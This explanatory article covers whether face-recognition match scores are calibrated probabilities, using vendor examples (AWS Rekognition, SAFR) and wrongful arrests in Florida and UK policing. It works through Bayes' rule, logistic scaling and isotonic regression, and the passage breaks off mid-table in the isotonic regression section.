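# Are face-recognition confidence scores calibrated, and why do they fail in poor light or low-quality images?

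## What is a match score, and what would make it calibrated?

Face recognition software compares images of faces to establish who a person is, or whether they are who they claim to be. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to search photograph databases for a stranger's name. All of these uses rely on a match score (also called a similarity score or comparison score), a number that a program computes from two images and that rises with the resemblance between the faces. Many products show a percentage next to a proposed match, and people tend to read "95%" as the chance that both pictures show the same person. That reading is correct only if the percentage is calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 pairs that receive 95% do show the same person.

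Research on face recognition goes back to the mid-1960s. Woodrow Bledsoe's group at the company Panoramic Research had people mark points on a face by hand, and a program then compared 20 distances between them, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review of the field. Neural networks displaced such methods after 2014, when Facebook researchers trained one on at least 800 photographs of each of 4,030 people. When the leading algorithms of 2023 searched a database of 12 million people's mugshots, 99.9 percent of searches returned the right entry. Those photographs were taken of cooperative subjects under standardised conditions, though, and accuracy drops steeply without those conditions. High accuracy alone also doesn't make the percentage on a screen correct, because that depends on how the software calculates it.

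### From two photographs to one number

Suppose someone submits a passport portrait and a frame from a camera above a shop door. A face detector first finds the face in each picture. RetinaFace, a widely used detector, also locates five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). In a step called alignment, the program uses these landmarks to rotate, crop and resize each face so that the features land in the same places. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), the training method behind much of today's open software, used crops of 112 × 112 pixels, and that size is still common. Other developers use up to 256 × 256, which is too coarse to show skin pores.

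A neural network then turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. The network is meant to place images of one person close together and images of different people far apart, whatever the lighting, pose or expression. ArcFace embeddings have 512 numbers. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) traces the loss of detail from a surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to a single score.

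That score is usually the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. For embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is the cosine of the angle between two arrows in a space of 512 dimensions. It equals 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An angle of 30 degrees gives about 0.87 and an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5. So a match score of 0.5 reports an angle of 60 degrees, and there is nothing "half" or "fifty-fifty" about it.

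The system decides whether two faces match by comparing the score with a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold by experiment, and it varies a lot even among systems built on the same kind of embedding. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a surveillance system, returns a match when the cosine passes 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which searches crowds for missing people, uses a threshold of 0.72. If these cosines were probabilities, City Sentinel would return some matches that were more likely wrong than right.

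The word "confidence" can mislead because it sometimes refers to a similarity score. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) requires a "confidence (cosine similarity)" above 0.4, along with a limit on distance, before it accepts a face as known. An operator looking at a dashboard would not see the explanation in brackets. Commercial scores are just as hard to interpret. Developers use scales such as 0 to 100, 2 to 3, or 0 to 19,000, and no standard governs them. The National Academies state that match scores are not probabilities or a "percentage match".

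### Genuine pairs, impostor pairs and two kinds of error

To measure how well a score separates people, testers need image pairs already known to show either the same person (genuine pairs) or two different people (impostor pairs). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face-recognition software. Its *A Tale of Two Errors* explains that NIST has each product compare millions of images and then sorts the scores into these two groups.

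A plot of how often each score occurs has two humps, one for impostor pairs and one for genuine pairs. For cosine scores, the impostor hump typically sits near zero, because the embeddings of unrelated people point in roughly unrelated directions, and the genuine hump sits further to the right. The tails of the humps overlap. Some impostor pairs score high because they are twins or other close relatives, and some genuine pairs score low because of ageing, injury or bad photography. A portrait compared with a badly focused picture of the same person can score as low as two clear portraits of strangers, so a low score may mean different people or only a poor image.

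A threshold t cuts across both humps, and each side of the cut has its own error:

FMR(t) = share of impostor pairs that score t or more

FNMR(t) = share of genuine pairs that score less than t

FMR is the false match rate and FNMR is the false non-match rate. Raising the threshold lowers FMR and raises FNMR, and because genuine and impostor scores overlap, no threshold brings both to zero. Testers therefore fix one rate and report the other. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that one algorithm had an FNMR of 0.0108 at an FMR of 0.000001 on border photographs. With the threshold high enough that only one impostor pair in a million reached it, roughly one genuine pair in 93 fell short. The algorithm ranked 112th in its category, among more than 350 submissions to the test, so its result suggests how an ordinary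 product performs rather than the best one.

Both rates describe comparisons between two images, which engineers call verification, or one-to-one matching. A phone does this when it checks the face in front of it against its owner's stored embedding. In identification, or one-to-many search, the system compares one image, the probe, with a collection of stored images, the gallery, and ranks the gallery by score. In a test report, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings that operators can usually adjust: how many of the top candidates the search returns, and the minimum score a candidate needs to be included. Police investigators commonly search without a minimum score, so they get a list of lookalikes every time, whether or not the gallery includes the person, and a human has to judge the candidates.

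*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, by Grother, Micheals and Phillips, treats verification as a search with a gallery of one. Verification and search therefore share the same mathematics, but a large gallery gives impostors many more chances to score high.

### What calibration requires

Error rates start from the truth and ask about the score: given two different people, how often does the score reach t? A user stands at the other end. The user has a number on the screen and wants to know the truth behind it. Calibration is a property of that second relation. Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *FairCal*, a study of face verification across ethnic groups, define it in the standard way. Stated confidence is calibrated if, for every value c,

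P(same person | stated confidence = c) = c

If match scores are calibrated, 80 percent of the pairs that score 0.8 show the same person. The same must hold at other scores, such as 0.3 and 0.99. The system is over-confident at a given score if the observed share is lower than the score, and under-confident if it is higher.

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, and with ranking ability, the tendency of genuine pairs to score higher than impostor pairs. A hypothetical test with 100 genuine pairs and 100 impostor pairs shows how the three differ.

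| System | Stated for every genuine pair | Stated for every impostor pair | Fewest errors at any threshold | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 0 of 200 | No |
| B | 100% | 0% | 0 of 200 | Yes |
| C | 50% | 50% | 100 of 200 | Yes |

System A ranks every genuine pair above every impostor pair and makes no mistakes with a threshold of 65 percent, but its percentages are badly wrong. The pairs it scores at 70 percent are all genuine and should score 100, while the pairs it scores at 60 percent are all impostors and should score 0. An operator who trusted a score of 60 percent would believe that a stranger was probably the wanted person. System C gives every pair 50 percent, and half of the pairs are genuine, so its scores are calibrated but can't distinguish genuine pairs from impostor pairs.

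Tests of ranking cannot detect the fault in system A. Squaring all of its outputs turns 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.49 and 0.36, but the pairs stay in the same order. Every match decision also stays the same if the threshold is squared, from 0.65 to 0.4225. The same is true of any other conversion that preserves order, which is why the scores can be repaired. Salvador and colleagues use pairs with known answers to learn a conversion from scores to probabilities. Because the probability always rises with the score, the conversion can correct the percentages without changing any match decision.

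Ranking and score strength also diverge in real searches, though less severely. In a 2019 evaluation on galleries of 12 million people, NIST found that for at least 5 percent of images, the search often ranked the right person first but with a weak score. A user who judged the match by its score would have had good reason to doubt a correct result.

The probability in the definition refers to pairs drawn from a particular population, so a system can be calibrated for one population and not for another. It can also be calibrated for a whole population but wrong about part of it, a problem that Salvador and colleagues raise for ethnic groups. The same can happen with image quality. Suppose 1,000 pairs all receive 95 percent, and 900 of them are sharp and 100 are dim. If 882 of the sharp pairs and 68 of the dim pairs are genuine, the total is 950, which matches the stated 95 percent. But only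 68 percent of the dim pairs are genuine, and a check of all 1,000 pairs together would not show this.

### Why the score does not come out as a probability

Neural networks that sort pictures into categories do produce probabilities, so it is fair to ask why face recognition should need a separate conversion. During training it does have something of the kind. Deng and colleagues trained ArcFace on sets that included one of 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people, with each person as a class. For every class the network learns a centre, a reference direction among the embeddings. A function called softmax then turns an image's angles to all of the centres into shares that add up to 1:

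P(person j) = e^(s · cos θⱼ) / Σₖ e^(s · cos θₖ)

Here θⱼ is the angle between the image and the centre of person j, the sum runs over everyone in the training set, and s is a constant, 64 in ArcFace. Training adjusts the network to raise the right person's share. ArcFace deliberately makes this harder by adding a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between an image and the right person's centre. An image at 30 degrees, with a cosine of 0.87, counts as if it were at 59 degrees, with a cosine of 0.52. The only way to reduce the penalty is to pull images of the same person closer together and push different people further apart. During training, the angle between an image and its own person's centre fell from around 90 degrees to around 30.

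Once training ends, Deng and colleagues must discard the layer that holds the centres and keep only the part that makes embeddings, because the people whom the system will compare were not in the training set. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a more recent face-recognition model, calls this the open-set problem because no person in the test is a class the network has learned. For example, the old layer has no entry for a traveller at a border gate, and since its shares must add up to 1, it would divide them among 85,000 other people. *SphereFace* (2017) had already concluded that recognising new people requires learning distances rather than sorting faces into classes.

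Even for people in the training set, the softmax shares would be poor evidence of how sure to be, because they depend so heavily on the constant s. Suppose there are only two people, and an image's cosines with their centres are 0.5 and 0.4. The first person's share is 99.8 percent if s is 64, but 73 percent if s is 10. Engineers choose s to make training go well, not to make the shares match observed frequencies.

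After training, match scores provide only an ordering of image pairs. *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) states the usual view that a larger cosine makes it more likely that two images show the same person, and that a network is better the further apart its score distributions for genuine and impostor pairs are. Both statements are true, but neither gives the share of pairs at a cosine of 0.6 that are genuine. A threshold adds little information. The developers of *Drishti* tested 200 pairs and found that 93 percent of those above 0.72 were genuine. That figure is an average over all pairs above the threshold, including those with near-perfect scores, so pairs right at 0.72 were probably genuine less often. It would also change with a different mix of genuine and impostor pairs.

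One rough way to estimate confidence is to measure how far the score is from the threshold, treating scores farther away as more certain. Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022), in *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition*, call this "intuitive confidence" and warn that it may mislead, especially if the operator has set the threshold for a very low false match rate. Such a threshold is far out in the tail of the impostor scores. A pair slightly above it is very likely genuine in a balanced test, but a pair the same distance below it may well be genuine too, and the system rejects it. The measure gives both decisions equal confidence, even though the rejection is more likely to be wrong. It also uses only the score, so a sharp pair and a blurred pair with the same cosine similarity get the same confidence.

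## Where do the percentages shown to users come from?

A "97%" displayed beside a face may be any of several quantities. It may be the detector's confidence that the picture contains a face at all, a match score on a scale that happens to end at 100, or a probability that somebody has checked against pairs with known answers. Only the last can count as calibrated. For example, a clear daylight photograph of a stranger can get 99.9 percent for containing a face, a middling match score, and a near-zero probability of showing the person being searched for. Vendors use the word "confidence" for both face detection and match scores, sometimes on the same page.

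### Amazon's Confidence and Similarity

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a face-recognition service called Rekognition, which other organisations build into their products. When a developer submits two pictures to its CompareFaces operation, the reply lists each matching face with two fields, Confidence and Similarity. According to *Comparing faces in images*, part of the AWS developer guide, Confidence is the level of certainty that the box drawn by the service contains a face. Similarity is the match score, from 0 to 100, and is the only one of the two that relates to the person's identity. In the guide's sample reply the values are 99.99 and 100, close enough that readers could easily confuse them.

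The guide contains such a swap in one of its sample programs. The samples are written in several programming languages, and most finish by printing that a face matches with some percentage "confidence". Nearly all of these print the Similarity value, but the sample for the second version of the Java toolkit prints Confidence. That program keeps every face with a similarity of 70 or more, so it could report a match with 99.99 percent confidence for a pair with a similarity of 71, because the second picture clearly showed a face. The sample is teaching material rather than part of a police system, but AWS publishes it for developers to build on, and a person who saw only the printed line could not spot the error.

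Another AWS product, *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, adds a confidence score for whether a selfie video shows a live person or an attempt to fool the camera, such as a recording or a deepfake. A bank's login system could therefore handle three AWS percentages for one customer, but only Similarity compares the customer with the photograph on file.

It is harder to say what a similarity of 95 means, because AWS describes similarity differently in different places. The most careful description is in its service card for face matching, a statement of intended uses and limits dated October 2024. There AWS says the score measures similarity, from 0 for very little to 100 for very high, and leaves the decision about identity to the customer. *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes similarity as a measure of "how likely two faces in an image are the same person",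 but adds that even 99 percent does not guarantee a match. *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* defines a confidence score as the probability that a prediction is correct, in a passage about recognising objects such as palm trees. For faces, it says the service measures the "likelihood" that two images show one person. An introductory AWS article treats confidence scores and similarity scores as the same thing.

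AWS gives no evidence in any of these statements that a similarity of 95 means a 95 percent chance of a match, though anyone who read them together would conclude that it does.

AWS publishes error rates for Rekognition in its service card. iBeta, an independent testing laboratory, ran the service with a threshold of 95 on images with good lighting, no blur and nothing covering the face, and split the results into six groups by skin tone and gender. The lowest share of genuine pairs accepted in any group was 99.97185 percent, and the lowest share of impostor pairs rejected was 99.99988 percent. At those rates, the service misses about one genuine pair in 3,550 and accepts about one impostor pair in 830,000. In a test with a million pairs of each kind, roughly 999,700 genuine pairs and one impostor pair would score 95 or more, so far more than 95 percent of the pairs with those scores would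 be genuine.

As with Drishti's 93 percent, an average over everything above the threshold doesn't show what happens at 95 itself. iBeta's images were also easy ones. In the same card, AWS describes one company that checks people with sharp, well-lit phone selfies and another that uses dimmer, blurrier images from a doorway camera, and warns that the two will probably see different error rates even if both use the service perfectly. It advises each customer to collect representative pairs, label them and test different thresholds. AWS also rules out faces that are too blurry and grainy for a human to recognise.

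### A scale that passes 100 percent

SAFR, a face-recognition system that can control doors, displays a percentage that is not a probability. The software measures how different two faces are, and an administrator sets the largest difference at which it will recognise someone. The default limit is 0.54. According to SAFR's support page on "match probability", a displayed value of 100 percent means that the faces differ by exactly this limit, and closer resemblances produce values above 100.

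SAFR's percentage shows how close a comparison comes to a threshold set by the administrator, so it is not a probability. SAFR's *How do I interpret the % match* tells operators how to read the percentage at the default setting.

| Displayed value | What SAFR tells operators |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | The match is certain |
| 93–100% | A close match, though too doubtful to open a door |
| 86–93% | Possibly the same person, but confidence is low |
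| 82–86% | The faces look alike, which is no basis for calling a match |
| 0–82% | The faces are different |

On SAFR's scale, 81 percent means a different face, whereas if it were a calibrated probability, about four in five pairs with that value would show the same person. The event viewer stops displaying the percentage once a face reaches 100, so an operator who sees "95%" there is looking at someone the system has not recognised. Because 100 percent is tied to the limit, an administrator who moves the limit changes the percentage for the same two photographs.

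The table gives an operator some idea of which results to act on, but it doesn't show how often the faces in each band turn out to be the right person. AWS doesn't give such figures for its similarity scores either, so neither company's documentation offers evidence of calibration. This finding covers only these two vendors, but it means a customer can't assume that "93" means the same thing in different products. In 2018 an outside expert told BuzzFeed News that confidence scores are very specific to the model that produces them, and that Amazon hadn't explained what its own scores meant.

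### What a threshold promises

Vendors give more advice about thresholds than about what individual scores mean. Rekognition's CompareFaces returns only faces with a similarity of at least 80 unless the customer chooses another value. That default became controversial in 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, ran photographs of all 535 members of Congress through the service and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that 80 percent suited general purposes but was the wrong setting for public safety, where it advised 99 percent. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* includes an extract of the reply. According to a chronology of Amazon's statements by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, an Amazon spokesperson recommended 95 percent to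 reporters the same day the company published the 99 percent figure.

At least one police customer used neither number. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold."

AWS still recommends a 99 percent threshold, with human review, for law enforcement. Its service card also includes a moratorium on police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, so the advice now applies to fewer tasks. An Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the moratorium covers only that use of Rekognition.

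Raising a threshold from 80 to 99 reduces false matches and increases missed ones, but it doesn't convert the score into a probability. If a threshold has been tested, we know what share of pairs showing two different people will score above it across many comparisons of images like those in the test. An individual result above the threshold may still be wrong, and the error rate may change with a different camera.

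British police figures show that a threshold can be very different from the accuracy of the results. Some forces use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and set it to ignore scores below 0.6. Of 2,077 alerts that London's Metropolitan Police received in 2024–25, 2,067 were correct, or 99.5 percent. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, calls the setting an "accuracy threshold of 0.6", which a reader could take to mean that the matches are 60 percent accurate. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 percent, which must be the ten incorrect alerts as a share of a much larger number, presumably all the faces that passed the cameras. All three percentages relate to one system at one setting, but none is the chance that an alert with a score of 0.61 is correct. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) recommends a stricter setting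 of 0.64, which the Home Office has adopted, but police remain free to go lower, according to Biometric Update.

### The Police National Database

In retrospective facial recognition, police search for a face after the event, often using a frame from a security or doorbell camera. UK forces mainly search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million searchable photographs of people in custody. The UK government's *Summary* (2025) covers an NPL test of Cognitec's algorithm, which runs these searches. At the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in more than 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database.

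The 99 percent figure measures how often the algorithm finds people who are in the gallery, so it isn't the probability that a returned face is right. If the person on the doorbell camera has never been in custody, every face the search returns is wrong, and the 99 percent figure excludes that search. How often a returned face is right depends on how often police search for people who aren't in the gallery and on how many lookalikes a gallery of 19 million contains.

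NPL also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. The threshold is a policy choice, as later changes to it show. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the authorities raised the threshold after the NPL finding, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, told chief constables of the change in November 2024. Later that month, after operational police complained, it lowered the threshold.

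A man whose custody photograph scored just under the higher threshold against a camera image would have been absent from the results early in the month and present at the end of it, even though the two pictures and the score were the same. An investigator who saw his face on the list would have had no more reason to suspect him than before. The Home Office has since chosen a replacement algorithm from Idemia and plans to make it available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

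### Two arrests in Florida

In November 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, responded to a report that a man at a McDonald's had tried to get a girl under 12 to leave with him. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* describes the investigation, based largely on the lawsuit that the ACLU later brought for Robert Dillon. The officer at the restaurant used his phone to photograph the security footage on the screen instead of taking a copy. Dillon's lawyers describe the image as low in resolution, with the suspect's face "partially shadowed and off-axis". Weeks later, with no leads, the investigating officer sent the pictures to other agencies. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through facial recognition and told him of a "93% match" to Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, some 300 miles away.

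Deputies arrested Dillon at his home in August 2024. He told them he hadn't left Fort Myers in two years. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his attorney produced evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident. His lawyers allege that the police passed over better leads. The suspect had collected food that someone ordered ahead, which suggests there was an account and a payment record, and the restaurant's manager recognised the suspect as a regular customer. A check of licence-plate readers hadn't found Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach around the time of the incident. These are claims in a lawsuit, and the defendants dispute who was at fault.

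The investigator's message described the number as a "match", but according to Reason, the police report said the software had concluded with 93 percent confidence that the suspect was Dillon. The report's wording makes it sound as if there were a 7 percent chance of a mistake. According to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, the search system, FACESNXT, uses Idemia's algorithms on about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photographs. Published accounts of the case don't explain what 93 means on the system's scale. On SAFR's unrelated scale, 93 would be on the border between a close match and a possible one, too low to unlock a door.

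The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACESNXT and is one of the defendants, denies responsibility. "Facial recognition results are never 'matches'", it replied to the suit, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. It blamed "a people problem" and said the officer who decided there was probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, was liable. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose investigator had reported the match, told local news that he would probably kick out of his office anyone who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause. Both offices agree with Dillon's lawyers that the result couldn't justify an arrest by itself, but they disagree about whether the people who supplied it share the blame.

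In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a stolen car from a stranger in a grocery store parking lot. Investigators searched with surveillance footage of the seller, and the face-recognition software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed him at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

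The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office called facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and said it was incorrect to assume that it had been the deciding factor. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was showing a photo lineup to the witness and his brother. A lineup adds less evidence than it seems to after a facial-recognition search. As the ACLU argues in Dillon's suit, the software picks an innocent person because he resembles the culprit, while the other faces in the lineup only resemble that innocent person. A witness who picks the closest likeness may therefore repeat the software's mistake.

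Accounts of the Richardson case differ on what the software compared. Biometric Update, drawing on a local television report, reports that a deputy matched the footage with a fake Georgia identity card used in the sale, but it doesn't make clear whether the card showed Richardson's face. It also calls the score "85 percent accuracy", but accuracy describes test results over many comparisons and makes no sense for a single pair of images.

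Another arrest by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office went wrong for a different reason. A sex offender sent an undercover officer two photographs taken from another man's Facebook page. Police ran them through FACESNXT and arrested the man in the pictures. Going by Biometric Update's account, the software identified him correctly. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 99 percent would not have helped him, because it would concern only whether two pictures show the same person, not who sent them.

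### How British investigators read the results

In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), reported on how forces use retrospective facial recognition. It found the technology valuable where officers used it appropriately. But according to its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they must corroborate a potential match through further enquiries. Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action" (quoted from the full report in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*).

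The Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users at the same time. Biometric Update reports that nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, and about a third didn't know that a match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Only 13 percent of eligible users took part, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. Investigators who receive the search results may know even less, because most available training is for the people who run the searches.

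The campaign group Big Brother Watch said the inspection showed that some officers treat "probability scoring as entirely accurate". That goes further than the passages quoted by HMICFRS and the press, which concern trust in potential matches and don't mention percentages. An officer can trust a search result too much without looking at its score. The inspectors also raised concerns about the quality of the images that police submit. Blurred photographs and frames with several faces made results less reliable, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which cites the Guardian.

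Dillon's case is better evidence about percentages, because the police report described a match score in words that fit a probability. No record shows whether any officer believed the odds were 93 in 100. Published accounts of Richardson's case give the 85 percent figure but not the words investigators used to pass it on.

Neither case shows how often such scores are wrong. The ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom US police arrested since 2019 after false facial recognition results, but there is no matching total of searches, and the count includes only wrongful arrests that someone discovered. A wrong result at 93 percent doesn't prove bad calibration either, because even in a perfectly calibrated system, seven of every hundred results with that score would show the wrong person, and Dillon could have been one of those people. The British total is known, at more than 300,000 search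 requests a year, but the inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to evaluate what the searches contributed, and they could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had led to any wrongful arrests. Measuring how often a score of 93 percent is right in either country would require collecting every result with that score, including those that police ignored, and checking how many showed the right person.

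## How is a match score turned into a probability?

Engineers turn a match score into a probability by counting how often genuine and impostor pairs receive it. Suppose they have 1,000 pairs of each kind, and 19 genuine pairs and one impostor pair score close to 0.40. A new pair drawn the same way that scores about 0.40 then has roughly a 19 in 20, or 95 percent, chance of being genuine. Few pairs score close to any particular value, and the methods for learning the conversion differ mainly in how they handle this shortage.

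### Bayes' rule

Let g(s) be the density of genuine scores at s, meaning the height of the genuine hump at that point when the area under the hump is 1. Let f(s) be the same for impostor scores. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio:

LR(s) = g(s) / f(s)

A likelihood ratio of 19 means that the score is 19 times more probable for a genuine pair than for an impostor pair. To get from there to the chance that a pair is genuine, we also need the prior, the probability of a match before anyone looks at the score. Bayes' rule combines the two:

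posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so 95 percent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If π is the prior, the rule in terms of probabilities is

P(same person | s) = π g(s) / (π g(s) + (1 − π) f(s))

With a prior of one half, π cancels and leaves g(s) / (g(s) + f(s)). *PIC-Score* (Neto, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula for face recognition and uses it as the default, but adds that an operator such as a border agency can use its own prior.

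The likelihood ratio depends on the software and the kinds of images and people it compares, so a developer can estimate it in advance. The prior depends on why someone is making the comparison, which the developer usually can't know. For the same reason, forensic scientists who compare voices often report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the court. Much of the theory here comes from their field, including van Leeuwen and Brümmer's *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013).

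Neto and colleagues multiply the likelihood ratios from several images of one person, which is valid if the scores are independent. Two images with a ratio of 19 each give 361, which raises an even prior to 99.7 percent, compared with 95 percent for one image. But successive frames from one camera share the same lighting and angle, so their scores are far from independent, and multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence.

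### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but they resemble those from a good system on good photographs. Impostor scores have a mean of 0.05 and genuine scores a mean of 0.65. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the prior probability of a genuine match is one half.

The formula for a normal density includes a constant that depends only on the standard deviation. Both humps have the same standard deviation, so the constant cancels in the ratio. Taking the natural logarithm leaves

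ln LR(s) = [(s − 0.05)² − (s − 0.65)²] / (2 × 0.10²)

Expanding the squares gives s² − 0.1s + 0.0025 for the first and s² − 1.3s + 0.4225 for the second. The s² terms cancel when we subtract, which leaves 1.2s − 0.42. Dividing by 0.02 gives

ln LR(s) = 60s − 21 = 60(s − 0.35)

The log likelihood ratio is therefore a straight line, and it crosses zero at 0.35, halfway between the two means. With even prior odds, the probability is

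P(same person | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−60(s − 0.35)))

For a probability of 95 percent, the log likelihood ratio has to be ln 19, or 2.94. Dividing that by 60 gives 0.049, so the score is 0.399. For 99 percent, the ratio has to be ln 99, or 4.60, so the score is 0.427.

| Match score | Angle between embeddings | Likelihood ratio (approx.) | Probability of same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.273 | 74.2° | 1/99 | 1% |
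| 0.350 | 69.5° | 1 | 50% |
| 0.399 | 66.5° | 19 | 95% |
| 0.427 | 64.7° | 99 | 99% |
| 0.500 | 60.0° | 8,100 | 99.99% |
| 0.650 | 49.5° | 66 million | over 99.99999% |

A score difference of 0.028, on a scale from −1 to 1, separates a 95 percent probability from a 99 percent one. That is less than two degrees of angle and less than a third of the standard deviation, so the scores of two equally good photographs of the same person could easily differ by more. An error of 0.028 in the position of the fitted curve could also turn 95 percent into 99 percent, and one in 20 of the pairs given 99 percent would then be impostors.

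Only about 1.3 percent of pairs in this example have scores between 0.273 and 0.427, where the probability rises from 1 percent to 99 percent, so a calibration set of 10,000 pairs would contain about 130 of them. Neto and colleagues had the same shortage with LFW and Morph, two collections of mostly frontal, well-lit faces. Scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlapped so little that calibration measurements in between became unstable. A system that separates people better therefore leaves less data for estimating intermediate probabilities.

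The likelihood ratio of 66 million at the top of the table can't be checked directly, because no one has that many impostor pairs with scores near 0.65. It rests entirely on the assumption that impostor scores follow a bell curve far out into the tail. Suppose that one impostor pair in 100,000 consists of identical twins, who score like genuine pairs. The likelihood ratio at 0.65 would then be about 100,000. With an even prior, the two ratios give practically the same percentage, but with a very low prior they could give very different ones.

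The chance that a pair with a given score is genuine differs from the share of genuine pairs at or above a threshold set at that score. In the example, when genuine and impostor pairs are equally common, a pair that scores exactly 0.399 has a 95 percent chance of being genuine. If an operator sets the threshold at 0.399, about 99.98 percent of the pairs at or above it are genuine.

### Logistic scaling

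Real developers don't know g and f. They have to learn the conversion from a calibration set, which should consist of pairs that the network didn't see in training. The simplest common method keeps the S-shaped curve of the worked example and learns its two constants:

P(same person | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

Here a sets how steeply the curve rises and b sets where it rises. In the worked example, a is 60 and b is −21. Engineers call this method logistic scaling or Platt scaling. *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (Platt, 1999) fitted such a curve to the outputs of support vector machines, classifiers whose scores aren't probabilities either.

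The usual way to find a and b is maximum likelihood, which selects the values that make the known answers most probable. The program gives each genuine pair a penalty of −ln P and each impostor pair a penalty of −ln(1 − P), then adjusts a and b to make the total as small as possible. A genuine pair given a probability of 99 percent adds 0.01 to the total, and one given 1 percent adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, later provided a version of the fitting procedure that avoids numerical problems.

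The curve is exactly right if both score distributions are normal and equally wide. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) shows step by step that the s² terms cancel only when the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) are equal. Otherwise an s² term remains, and the log likelihood ratio is no longer a straight line. Cosine scores can't be exactly normal in any case, because they can't go below −1 or above 1.

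If someone is willing to assume normal humps of equal width, there is no need for repeated adjustment. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer derive the constants directly:

a = (m₁ − m₀) / v and b = −a (m₁ + m₀) / 2

where m₁ is the average genuine score, m₀ is the average impostor score and v is their shared variance. In the worked example this gives 0.60 / 0.01 = 60 and −60 × 0.35 = −21. They tried the shortcut on 25 sets of voice comparisons, with recordings that ranged from a few seconds to whole telephone conversations. On a cost measure that penalises misleading likelihood ratios, it averaged 0.375, against 0.376 for ordinary logistic fitting and 0.370 for the best that any order-preserving conversion could have achieved. Even so, they don't recommend it as a general technique, since it is likely to fail when scores are far from normal. They also observed that the system they tested produced more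 normal-looking scores than older voice systems did, including one that used cosine scores.

Logistic scaling has only two constants to fit, a and b, so it needs relatively little data. But the shape of its curve is fixed, so if the true curve rises slowly at first and then steeply, no choice of a and b will reproduce it.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The standard procedure, which statisticians call pool adjacent violators, begins by sorting the calibration pairs by score and writing 1 for each genuine pair and 0 for each impostor pair. Wherever a higher-scoring pair has a smaller value than its neighbour below, the procedure replaces both values with their average, and it continues until no such reversals remain. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, gives an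 example with seven pairs:

| Step | Lowest score | | | | | | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
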